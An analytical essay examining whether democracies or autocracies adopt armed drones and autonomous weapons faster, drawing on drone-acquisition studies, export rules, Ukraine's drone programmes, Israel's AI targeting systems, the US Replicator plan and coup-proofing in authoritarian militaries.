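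Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, suggested an economic reason in 2024. Autonomous weapons may be very cheap, he argued, so they would suit a country with plenty of money and access to suppliers but few skilled people. That describes rich autocracies better than democracies, which have invested more in education and training. Matheny called this only a possibility.

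Whether Matheny is right depends on how much skill it still takes to use the machines. Someone has to maintain them, protect their communications and work out where they are useful. If a buyer can hire foreign contractors to do this, money can make up for missing skills, and a wealthy Gulf monarchy might do very well. If effective use takes a well-trained army, cheap autonomous weapons will mostly help countries that already have one. Any advantage would go particularly to rich autocracies. China has many engineers, so his argument does not explain why it should benefit more than the United States.

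### Both ends of the scale

If casualty aversion draws democracies to armed drones and distrust of soldiers draws autocracies to them, both should be keener to acquire them than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) found roughly this pattern in *Droning On*. They assembled the first systematic data set on which countries had obtained drones and compared the countries' political systems, security threats and technical abilities. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

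Armed drone programmes were more common in both autocracies and democracies than in the mixed regimes between them. A researcher who looked only for a steady rise or fall from autocracy to democracy could miss this pattern, because the high values at the two ends would partly cancel out. The pattern also fits the handicap claim badly. If answering to voters slowed adoption, and nothing else differed, programmes should be rarer in democracies than in mixed regimes, where voters have less power.

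Still, the pattern does not prove that the two motives are the cause. Mixed regimes should have some of each, since many hold elections that matter a little and have rulers who greatly fear coups, so one might expect them to be eager buyers too. They also tend to be poorer and less stable than full democracies, which may hold them back. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that technical capacity strongly predicts which countries get the most advanced drones, and that countries with territorial disputes or terrorism are more likely to seek drones.

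### Four times or eight times as likely?

In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) used yearly data from 1994 to 2019 to study which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them. Regime type made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. Countries seeking higher international status, a motive unrelated to casualties or mutiny, were also more likely to pursue them.

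Sources give two figures for the later gap. ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones* reports that non-democracies were over four times as likely to pursue armed drones once China had entered the market. The researchers' own Foreign Affairs essay, as it appears in Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, puts the figure at "more than eight times" as likely to acquire them between 2011 and 2019. The figures most likely differ because one measures pursuit and the other acquisition. The blog DroneXL (2020) applied the fourfold figure to acquisition, which seems to be a mix-up.

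The gap is larger in acquisition than in pursuit, as one would expect if supply was the problem. Many democracies may have wanted armed drones and failed to find a seller. If voters were the main obstacle, more of the gap should appear earlier, when governments decide whether to pursue the weapons. Voters may explain some of the fourfold gap in pursuit, but supply can affect pursuit too, since a defence ministry has little reason to start a programme for drones that nobody will sell it.

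The eightfold figure is also less precise than it sounds. According to Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), three countries had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more got them by 2019. That is two countries a year, or about 1% of the world's states, so even a country with eight times a democracy's chance was unlikely to get them in a given year. At least three of the new owners were democracies, including France and two of China's customers. With so few democratic buyers, two or three more would have shrunk the ratio considerably.

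Small numbers are an even bigger problem before 2011, when the only owners were the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. A statistical test can hardly establish an effect of regime type on acquisition from three cases, so "no significant effect" in this period does not mean that regime type was irrelevant. But all three owners were democracies, so the early record contains no sign of a democratic handicap.

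### The seller's rules

Before China began exporting, a country that wanted armed drones usually had to either build them or persuade the United States or Israel to sell them. Demand far exceeded supply. E-IR's *Kill Empowerment* reports that about 40 countries that owned drones were trying to arm them.

The Missile Technology Control Regime was a large obstacle to American drone sales. A group of countries made this voluntary agreement in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members agree that in most circumstances they will not export systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometres. The agreement treated drones as missiles because most drones in 1987 were targets for testing missiles or flew one way. The Reaper exceeded both limits, so the agreement restricted its sale even though it is a reusable aircraft.

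In 2015, the United States began requiring buyers to promise to obey international humanitarian law and not to use armed drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. China has not joined the missile agreement. It claims to follow the guidelines and says that the drones it exports fall just below the limits, but it asks much less about how buyers will use them. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, said that one of China's main advantages in selling arms is that it makes no demands about other governments' internal policies.

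Eleven of the 18 new owners bought from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies in the year they first acquired the drones. The United States exported armed drones only to France in the same period. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites figures from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade, showing that China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries over about a decade.

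This can produce a gap between democracies and autocracies even if voters play no part. Say 20 democracies and 20 autocracies want armed drones equally, but only the United States makes them, and it refuses to sell to almost everyone. Few countries in either group get any. Then China starts selling. Most of the autocracies are willing to buy from China, but many of the democracies are American allies that would rather not depend on Chinese equipment. More autocracies than democracies end up with drones, although voters' opinions haven't changed in any of the countries.

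Some democracies had to wait for the seller's approval. Italy wanted to arm its Reapers but got American permission only in November 2015, more than three years after it first asked. Germany's long argument over arming its Herons shows that voters and their parties can also cause delay. But such disputes existed before 2011, while the supply of Chinese drones changed around that year.

Accountability may have affected arms sales. Members of Congress and human rights groups dislike sending weapons to governments that might use them on protesters, and the American conditions reflect that concern. China could use the opening to build military ties with many countries, including some American partners. Defenders of the handicap claim could count the lost sales and influence as a disadvantage of democracy, but losing exports is different from being slow to arm one's own forces. The missile agreement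 is also a poor example of democratic scruples, since Russia belongs to it.

If supply caused the gap, the gap should shrink once democracies can buy from someone else. In July 2020 the Trump administration loosened its export rules for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which include the Reaper. Turkey has also become a major exporter, and its customers include democracies such as Poland and Romania as well as Mali's military government. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann predicted in 2020 that easier American sales would erode the advantage of non-democracies. Their data stop in 2019, just before the largest expansion. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos write in Lawfare that 40 states used drones by 2023, up from 16 in 2018. An analysis that included those years would be the best available test of the supply explanation.

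A few other statistical studies address the question with weaker data. *An Analysis on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)* (Büyüksavaş 2021), a master's thesis at Sabancı University in Turkey, tested the idea that leaders who answer to their publics have more armed drones because drones save them from having to explain soldiers' deaths. It found some support when it compared levels of democracy, but no significant difference between types of authoritarian regime. The thesis adds little evidence for either side because it relies on the imports and exports that governments report to the United Nations. These figures leave out drones that a country builds for itself, and buyers and sellers often report different numbers for the same deal. The thesis also contradicts itself, since one chapter predicts that less democratic states will own more drones.

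*Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by Unver and Ertan, used three data sets on the AI trade to examine whether democracies import AI from the United States and autocracies from China. Both exporters sell to both kinds of country, and China sells to more countries. The paper found that regime type helps explain where American AI goes but not where Chinese AI goes. Here too, sellers' choices, especially American ones, create part of the difference between regimes. Much of this AI has no military use, so the result is only suggestive for weapons. Surveillance AI may be an exception. China exports it disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, which buy more in years of domestic unrest. This fits the idea that insecure rulers want machines to help control their people.

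### From piloted drones to autonomous weapons

All the drone studies are about aircraft that a person flies. Governments may have different motives for adopting weapons that choose their own targets, so the studies can't settle what will happen with those weapons.

A democracy saves the most lives by taking the crew out of the aircraft, which a remotely piloted drone already does. Someone flying a Reaper from Nevada is far from the fighting, so replacing them with software would do little to make them safer. Horowitz thinks AI could reduce the risk to soldiers further, but this is more likely on the ground and near the front. Pilots of small drones in Ukraine often work within a few kilometres of the fighting, and Russian forces hunt them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that Ukraine's defence ministry has reported drones that can finish a mission after losing contact with the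 operator, and that the ministry names lower risk to personnel as one of its aims. But a drone that steers itself over the last stretch to a target a human picked does not choose whom to attack, and people still fly most drones in that war.

According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), official statements and research projects point towards taking soldiers out of direct combat, both to reduce casualties and to fight more effectively. An army can do much of this with remote control. But if radio jamming makes remote control unreliable, the army has to choose between autonomy and putting soldiers back in danger, and casualty aversion would then strongly favour autonomy.

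A drone's pilot may refuse to fire on a crowd, so an authoritarian ruler who fears disobedience gains from replacing piloted drones with autonomous weapons. This change may serve the authoritarian motive better than the democratic one, even if the earlier move from crewed aircraft to drones served both about equally.

Democratic publics may also push less hard for autonomy than they did for drones, since the autonomous weapon had the lowest ratings in *Beyond Killer Robots*. A politician who wants to protect soldiers can usually propose a remotely piloted drone or a better-armoured vehicle and avoid a debate over autonomous weapons. Once those alternatives fail, the politician has to weigh voters' dislike of autonomous weapons against their dislike of military deaths, and no one has yet measured which is stronger in a real war.

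Supply will probably be different as well. The missile agreement limits range and payload but has no rule about who or what selects the target. A small attack drone weighs far less than the payload limit, and once a developer has trained the software, copying it costs very little. Ordinary chips and commercial AI are easier to buy than a Reaper, which should make it harder for any one exporter to decide which regimes get autonomous weapons first. But exporters could still matter a great deal to countries that cannot build their own. In November 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were already selling drones in the Middle East that they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes.

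## Where have democracies moved faster, and what slowed them elsewhere?

Ukraine has almost certainly used more AI-guided drones in combat than any other democracy. The United States, which is far richer, landed a drone autonomously on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and then decided not to develop it into a weapon. Ten years later it promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems and delivered hundreds. There is no sign that public opposition caused either American failure. But accountability to the public doesn't explain most of Ukraine's speed either, because much of the pressure to move quickly came from the war.

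### From the front to the workshop

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, a group of Ukrainian volunteers called Aerorozvidka began building drones for the army. They later developed Delta, a digital map that shows units what drones, satellites and informants have spotted. The defence ministry disbanded the group's military unit in 2019 and revived it in October 2021, as fears of a Russian invasion grew. The government formally adopted Delta only in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war. Ukraine had free elections throughout the years it neglected the project.

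The ministry now ties some of what units receive to what they do in combat. A unit reports a strike or supply run in Delta, checkers verify it, and the software awards points. The unit can spend them on Brave1 Market, an online shop run by Brave1, a state agency that has supported defence start-ups since 2023. Officials could change what units tried to do by changing the rewards. In late 2025, killing a Russian soldier earned 12 points and capturing one with a drone's help earned 120. Delta began crediting supply runs by ground robots that December, and checkers verified 4,300 runs from 82 units in two weeks, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). By mid-2026, troops had used points to order ground robots worth almost 1.9 billion hryvnias (more than $40 million), according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Machines instead of people* (2026).

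Manufacturers can see from these orders which designs soldiers want, and many send engineers to the front to hear complaints in person. The ministry has also made it easier to sell an improved design. Some of its contracts specify what a drone must do instead of naming a model, according to Ukrinform's *One million FPV drones delivered to Ukrainian army this year*. A company can therefore probably change a camera or radio without negotiating a new contract. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026) reports that the ministry approved 413 drone systems for military use in the first half of 2026, 73% more than in the same period of 2024.

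The length of a cycle depends on what is changing. Programmers can send new guidance software to the front in days or weeks, while a new aircraft takes months. One company in the Brave1 programme went from a prototype interceptor, a drone that destroys other drones, to a successful combat trial in less than a year. Soldiers at the front, not peacetime testers, decided which versions to keep, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The nine-day figure that officials often quote is the average delivery time on DOT-Chain Defence for drones already in stock, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). DOT-Chain Defence is a second online marketplace where units choose drones and the state pays.

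In 2025 these marketplaces supplied only a small part of the total. The armed forces were due to receive 3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year, explosive aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using an onboard camera. Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, reports that the state procurement agency supplied 2.4 million, mostly through direct contracts with manufacturers, and that DOT-Chain supplied about 200,000. Soldiers' choices helped officials decide what to buy, but most of the drones came through very large ministry orders.

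Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The same article puts American production of combat drones at about 100,000 a year. Ukraine later raised its 2026 target to 10 million, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. The comparison with the United States makes Ukraine look further ahead than it is, because most Ukrainian drones are small, cost a few hundred dollars and fly once, and a country at peace has no reason to use up millions of them.

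### What the software does in late 2026

Ukraine automates its drones largely because of radio jamming. If a Russian jammer cuts the link in the last seconds of an attack, the pilot usually loses the drone. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target and the software steers the drone into it. *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that the software takes over for the final several hundred metres. According to the military blog Trench Art, terminal guidance came into large-scale use in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones that strike well behind the front. Long-range drones can also navigate without GPS by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

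According to a widely quoted 2025 estimate, automated guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones a unit needs for each hit falls from almost seven to fewer than one and a half. The estimate seems to rely on what drone makers and users told researchers, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary units or bad weather.

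The most autonomous weapon in wide use may be the Hornet, a small polystyrene aircraft that carries explosives and crashes into its target. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, and that AI guided most of the strikes. The Hornet can detect, track and attack a target by itself. If it does so without anyone approving the target, it fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, but the source did not say how often that happens. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes an operator flying it with two cameras. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of the drones striking Russia follow pre-programmed routes, but a drone can do that without choosing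 what to attack.

In air defence, the interceptor from Brave1 automated 95% of the steps between launch and the destruction of a Russian attack drone. The operator still chose what to attack by clicking on a target, and this choice matters most for law and ethics. Such interceptors were rare in mid-2026. A New York Times article by Maria Varenikova, which the blogger JL (2026) reposted in June, reported dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russian attack drones since the previous November. Ukraine had built 100,000 interceptors of all kinds in 2025, according to its National Security and Defense Council.

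Ground robots have spread quickly in Ukraine, mostly as remote-controlled carriers. They made 7,511 supply and evacuation runs in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Robots at work* (2026). A typical load is 200 to 300 kilograms. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that robots handle 70% of one brigade's frontline supplies. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days. A Ukrainian general predicted that units using robots actively could need up to 30% fewer infantry at the front by the end of 2026.

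CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found in 2025 that Ukraine had automated parts of the process but that people still played a critical role in decisions to attack. Judging by the Hornet, software appears to have taken on more since then. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned in October 2026 that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

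It is harder to say how much all this has helped Ukraine fight. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council credits FPV drones with more than 60% of Russian losses in 2025. But drones, unlike artillery shells, film their own attacks, so a count that relies on video will favour them. *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, quotes an analyst who thought better use of drones had helped Ukrainian defences, but gave much more credit to combining them well with infantry and artillery.

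### Ukraine is an unusual democracy

Ukraine is fighting for its survival, which changes what its soldiers and citizens will accept. A unit under attack may take a drone that works half the time if it would otherwise have none, whereas a defense ministry in peacetime would send it back for more tests. Ukraine's speed is therefore weak evidence of whether Germans or Canadians would tolerate the same shortcuts.

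Ukraine's voters also have less power than usual. In February 2025 parliament affirmed that national elections cannot take place under martial law and extended Zelenskyy's mandate until martial law ends, as JURIST's *Ukraine parliament says no elections during wartime under martial law* (2025) reports. Parliament has since extended martial law to 29 January 2027, according to iPress' *Рада продовжила воєнний стан та мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року*. Even before the invasion, Ukraine scored only 4 on the Polity index, so some researchers would count it as a mixed regime.

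Ukraine's defence industry received $6.7 billion in international support in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council. The Hornet's guidance system comes from Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls the company a key player in Ukraine's use of military AI. Ukraine's own 2025 budget set aside about $18.5 billion for drones made in Ukraine, before a further increase in July, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre.

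The Ukrainian public still makes demands, and it recently backed a minister known for modernisation. In July 2026 Zelenskyy removed the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had promoted drones and the points system. Fedorov's relations with General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander of the armed forces, had broken down, according to PBS's *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up*. A critic quoted in WNYC's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* accused Syrskyi of blocking modernisation. Thousands of people protested over several weeks, and Fedorov called for wartime elections, but parliament appointed his successor in August, as Michael West Media's *New Ukrainian defence minister takes office* (2026) reports.

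The protests were probably not only about drones. *Consolidating presidential power* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes the reshuffle as part of Zelenskyy's effort to gather power, which many Ukrainians dislike. Still, the handicap claim depends on the public holding back a willing military, and in this dispute many citizens defended a reformer whose supporters thought the army's commander was the obstacle.

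### Israel's target lists

Israel has also adopted military AI quickly under an elected government, though its best-known systems are for decision support. In 2018, Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* called Israel a classic example of an economy with more capital than labour and reported that it was already paying for AI to predict rocket launches and analyse video.

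One Israeli system, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. Another system, Lavender, rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

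The officers alleged that people hardly checked these names. They said the army approved Lavender for wide use after a sample suggested it was right about 90% of the time, and that an officer might then spend 20 seconds on a target, mainly confirming that the target was a man. If 10% of the full list was wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed. The officers also said the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

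The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The New York Times later interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported that an order on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. That supports the allegation about civilian deaths, but it doesn't confirm how long officers spent on each name.

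If the allegations are true, Israel gained speed partly by dropping checks, and its voters did not prevent this. Hamas had just killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and the Israeli public overwhelmingly wanted a strong response. The people a mistake would kill lived in Gaza and could not vote in Israeli elections. Accountability to the public can therefore leave a government free to take risks with people outside that public. It is unclear whether the speed made Israel's attacks more effective, because nobody has published a comparison of Lavender's accuracy with that of analysts working without it.

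### The Navy chooses a tanker

An American strike drone met resistance from a different source. Northrop Grumman built two X-47B aircraft to show the US Navy that a drone could operate from an aircraft carrier. One landed on a carrier in July 2013 and refuelled in flight in April 2015. The Navy had planned a successor for reconnaissance and perhaps strikes. In 2016 it instead asked for a drone that would mainly refuel crewed fighters, and this drone became the MQ-25.

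Horowitz's explanation, bureaucratic resistance, follows from his theory that armed forces struggle to adopt technology that disrupts what they see as their main task or threatens their highest-status members. Project Maven's software did neither, since no pilot's career depended on watching drone video. A strike drone would have competed with naval pilots, whereas a tanker drone helps them fly farther.

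The Navy also had practical reasons for its choice. Its carrier fighters were spending perhaps a fifth or more of their flights refuelling one another, which wore them out, and a stealthy strike drone would have cost much more than a tanker. Horowitz gives the case as an illustration and does not try to separate these motives. Whichever mattered more, the public was not the obstacle. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and was the programme's most powerful elected overseer, wanted a more ambitious aircraft than the Navy did. In 2015 he urged the Pentagon to build one that could strike targets in defended airspace.

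### Replicator delivers hundreds

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in 18 to 24 months. She wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people with machines that the United States could accept losing. The plan covered aircraft and boats, including the Switchblade 600, a small drone that crashes into its target.

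The Pentagon had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. It kept most of the quantities secret, but *Autonomous Systems Wage War* describes the plan as falling short of expectations. People familiar with the programme told reporters that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build in the planned numbers. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could direct large numbers of drones from different manufacturers. It then moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

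None of these reasons involves public unease about autonomous weapons. Congress caused some delay by passing the 2024 defence budget almost six months late, since the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes without a budget. But the budget was late because of a general dispute over federal spending. Legislators let the Pentagon move money to Replicator, which was to receive about $500 million in 2024 and a similar amount in 2025, less than 0.1% of each year's defence budget.

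Replicator delivered hundreds of systems in two years, which is fast for the Pentagon, whose large programmes often take a decade or more. The original promise may have been unrealistic. A drone for a war over Taiwan must fly much farther over water than a Ukrainian drone crossing a front line, so it needs a bigger engine and better communications. That makes it more expensive and harder to mass-produce in any political system.

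### Do critics make weapons better?

Accountability may slow democracies down, but some scholars argue that it also makes their weapons better. Officers and companies have reasons to hide faults in their own programmes, while journalists, auditors and opposition politicians have reasons to look for them. If they find a fault in a few early machines, the military can fix it before buying thousands. Early discovery is especially important with software, because the same error can exist in every copy.

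The scholar Johannes Thumfart develops this idea as the "democratic offset". He accepts that authoritarian states may gain an advantage in AI by collecting data without restriction, and proposes three ways democracies could make up for it. Soldiers should be able to challenge a system's recommendations, and the system should be able to warn them about an unlawful order. Developers should consult the people concerned and build at least one alternative model of the same situation, so that users don't mistake one representation for the truth. Citizens should take part in defence themselves, for example by analysing public images or flying civilian drones.

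Ukraine fits the last part well. Volunteers built Delta, and civilians have raised money for drones and helped locate Russian troops. It offers less evidence for the other two, since the points system gives soldiers a choice of equipment but no open debate about the models inside it. Thumfart treats his claims about openness and better AI as speculation that other researchers should test. One of his examples is also evidence against a simple link with democracy, because Stanislav Petrov, who decided in 1983 that a satellite warning of an American missile attack was false, was a Soviet officer.

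Better measurements exist for an older weapon, the Patriot missile battery, which can fire automatically. The US Army used Patriots against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and first claimed a success rate of about 80% over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage of the attacks and argued that the Patriots had destroyed very few warheads. By the time of a congressional hearing in April 1992, the Army had lowered its figures to 70% and 40%. Congress's auditors then found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead.

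Without scrutiny from a free press and the legislature, the Army and its commanders in the next war might have continued to believe the Army's first estimate. This scrutiny corrected beliefs about the weapon, but the case doesn't show that it improved the weapon, because engineers were already working on a better missile. Even after this scrutiny, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. Investigators criticised, among other things, how operators had been trained to trust the automation.

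Ukraine offers a smaller case in which openness protected the drone budget. In July 2025 its parliament stripped two anti-corruption agencies of their independence, then restored it nine days later after street protests. Two days after that, the agencies announced arrests over a contract for FPV drones worth about $240,000, which they said included an overcharge of roughly $80,000, a third of the price. Nobody knows how common such contracts were or how many the agencies deterred.

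No one appears to have properly tested the democratic offset by comparing how long open and closed militaries take to find and fix similar faults. Openness also carries risks, since an enemy can read a public audit and learn where a weapon fails. Its benefit is smallest for secret systems, which outsiders cannot examine. Still, the Patriot case gives good reason to doubt that critics only cause delay.

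### Which advantages come from democracy?

War accounts for much of Ukraine's speed. The clearest evidence is that the state neglected Delta before the invasion and made it the centre of its drone effort afterwards. Because Russia jams and shoots down drones every day, Ukrainian engineers can also test their work constantly, in a way no peacetime programme can match. Russia has faced the same pressure and also adapted quickly.

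The private technology sector also mattered. Many Ukrainian engineers worked for American companies before the war. An expert interviewed by GZERO Media said Ukraine had a larger pool of talent than Russia, and thought a stronger patriotic movement had led more software engineers to join the army. Israel also has a large technology industry, and many of its engineers serve as reservists. Israel's wealth helped it pay for its systems, and foreign money helped Ukraine, but Replicator fell short despite the Pentagon's far larger budget.

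The most plausible way democracy helped was by letting people organise without permission. Aerorozvidka could start a military project outside the state, soldiers could complain about bad equipment, and small companies could compete with established ones. But these are freedoms of an open society, and a country can have many of them even if voters have little influence over defence policy. The effect of public accountability itself is easier to see in the protests and the anti-corruption cases, which may have done more to limit corruption than to speed up adoption.

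The Hornet suggests that American public opinion has little to do with American delays. An American company developed it even though more Americans oppose building autonomous weapons than support it, and Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months. Replicator could draw on the same country's engineers and investors, and it delivered hundreds of systems in two years. The two are not equivalent, since the Hornet costs about $6,000 and would be of limited use over the Pacific. But American companies could clearly build such weapons quickly for a customer that needed them at once and would accept something simple.

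## What holds authoritarian militaries back?

Authoritarian governments can buy drones without a budget committee's consent, but many fear their own officers and make it dangerous to report theft or failure. These problems help explain why Russia had so few useful drones when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, though they did not stop it from catching up over the next three years. In China, purges of generals and arms executives have delayed some weapons, but there is no public evidence that they have delayed its uncrewed systems.

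### Officers good enough to be dangerous

An officer who can win battles can also lead troops against the ruler. Coup-proofing means organising an army to prevent this, for example by promoting officers for loyalty and dividing commands. In *The Dictator's Army*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2015) uses coup-proofing to explain why some authoritarian armies fight well and others badly. Her article *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge, 2016) describes two opposite ways to run an army.

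| | Army organised to fight other armies | Army organised to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Officers rise by merit, and those who perform poorly lose their commands | Officers rise through loyalty or family ties, and success in battle can end a career |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, with small and large units | Restricted, especially with live ammunition or near the capital |
| Command | Officers in the field make many decisions, under one clear chain of command | Headquarters decides even small matters, and the ruler controls key units directly |
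| Information | Units report honestly and share what they learn | Units can't talk freely to each other, and officers hide bad news |

Talmadge did not study drones, but her argument implies that coup-proofed armies will be slow to use them well. Suppose that enemy jamming brings down most of a unit's drones. In an army organised to fight, a lieutenant tries another frequency, tells the neighbouring unit what worked and asks the factory for a better radio. In a coup-proofed army, the lieutenant needs permission to try anything, and complaining about the radio means criticising the well-connected general who bought it. The coup-proofed army will therefore keep losing drones for longer, even if both armies use the same model.

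Autonomy could make up for some of this, since a drone that steers itself needs less initiative from a lieutenant. This would make autonomy more appealing to rulers who already like machines because machines do not mutiny. But enemies change their jamming and camouflage, and someone near the front still has to notice and get the software updated.

Rulers may know that coup-proofing weakens their armies and do it anyway. A coup can remove them overnight, whereas even a large war usually leaves time to recover. Talmadge therefore expects a ruler who faces both dangers to guard against the coup first. Her argument that rulers who fear coups also hold back technical expertise, because it makes officers more dangerous, is more controversial. James Quinlivan, who studied Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, thought these rulers would train experts, because experts understand how easily a coup can fail.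 If Quinlivan is right, a coup-proofed army could still be good at running complicated machines.

Talmadge expects military dictatorships and regimes built around one person to fear coups most, while a well-organised ruling party may be as safe from them as a stable democracy. She cites China's victories in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as apparent examples of a party state whose army could concentrate on fighting. Weak democracies can be as exposed to coups as dictatorships. Thailand, for example, had coups in 2006 and 2014.

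Rulers can also change course. Stalin gutted the Soviet officer corps from 1937, then adopted more of the practices that help win wars once Germany became the greater danger. Saddam Hussein similarly let his Republican Guard train hard and promote able officers late in Iraq's war with Iran.

### Theft that nobody can safely report

In every country with a large military, suppliers have an incentive to charge more and deliver less. If a company bribes the official who inspects its work, defective equipment reaches soldiers, who usually notice. In a country with a free press and independent auditors, they can report the defects to someone the official does not control. Where the official's party controls the auditors, courts and newspapers, a soldier who complains may only draw attention to himself. The defects then tend to stay hidden until a war exposes them or the official loses political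 protection.

A ruler can order a crackdown on corruption, but this is a poor substitute for routine audits. Officials under suspicion stop signing contracts, including honest ones, and outsiders cannot tell whether the accused stole money or backed the wrong faction.

Alleged corruption contributed to delays in Russia's Altius, a heavy drone comparable to the American Reaper. A design bureau in Kazan began work on it in 2011. In 2018 police arrested the bureau's director on embezzlement charges, and the defence ministry gave the project to another company. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had no working Altius fleet. The drone also had technical problems, so the alleged theft explains only part of the delay.

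### What frightened people do to data

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI could make autocrats worse informed. People under a dictator hide what they think, and officials tell their superiors what they want to hear. AI trained on this information learns the same distortions. Its output looks objective, so the ruler trusts it more than he would a flatterer. When he acts on it, people respond to his policies by hiding more, which makes the next round of data worse. Democracies have biased data too, but elections, reporters and courts give them more chances to find the errors.

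The political scientist Eddie Yang describes a related problem, the "digital dictator's dilemma", in which the more a government represses people, the less it can learn from their behaviour. He trained software to predict what Chinese censors would delete, and found that it became less accurate as earlier censorship removed more information from the data. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) adds that rulers would face a hard choice even with better data. Software set to flag people on slight evidence accuses loyal citizens and causes a backlash, while software that requires strong evidence misses real opponents.

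*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that the data authoritarian states collect through surveillance can speed up AI research, though repression can also hurt innovation. A state that constantly films its streets, for example, will have plenty of footage for training software to recognise faces and vehicles.

These arguments are mainly about governing civilians, and they apply to only some military AI. A photographer's fear doesn't change how a tank looks in a photograph, so an autonomous drone trained on images should be little affected. The danger is greater for decision-support systems that rely on what people report. If officers always report that exercise attacks succeeded and that their units are ready, planning software will recommend attacks that the army can't carry out.

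Rulers make such mistakes without AI. The working paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* models how repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression reduces the immediate danger to a dictator but means he would lose more if he fell from power, and the people who know better cannot stop him.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's best-documented failure with an uncrewed weapon is the Uran-9, a remote-controlled ground robot the size of a small tank, with a 30-millimetre cannon. Its makers had promoted it for two years before the army took it to Syria for its first combat trial. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, described the results to a Russian security conference in April 2018. Bendett (2018) summarises his talk in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*.

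The operator was supposed to control the robot from up to three kilometres away, but among low buildings the link worked over only 300 to 500 metres. The army recorded 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. The cannon fired late or not at all, and the robot had to stop before it could shoot. Parts of its suspension and tracks were also unreliable. Anisimov concluded that uncrewed ground systems would not be able to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years, except perhaps in one-way attacks on fortified positions.

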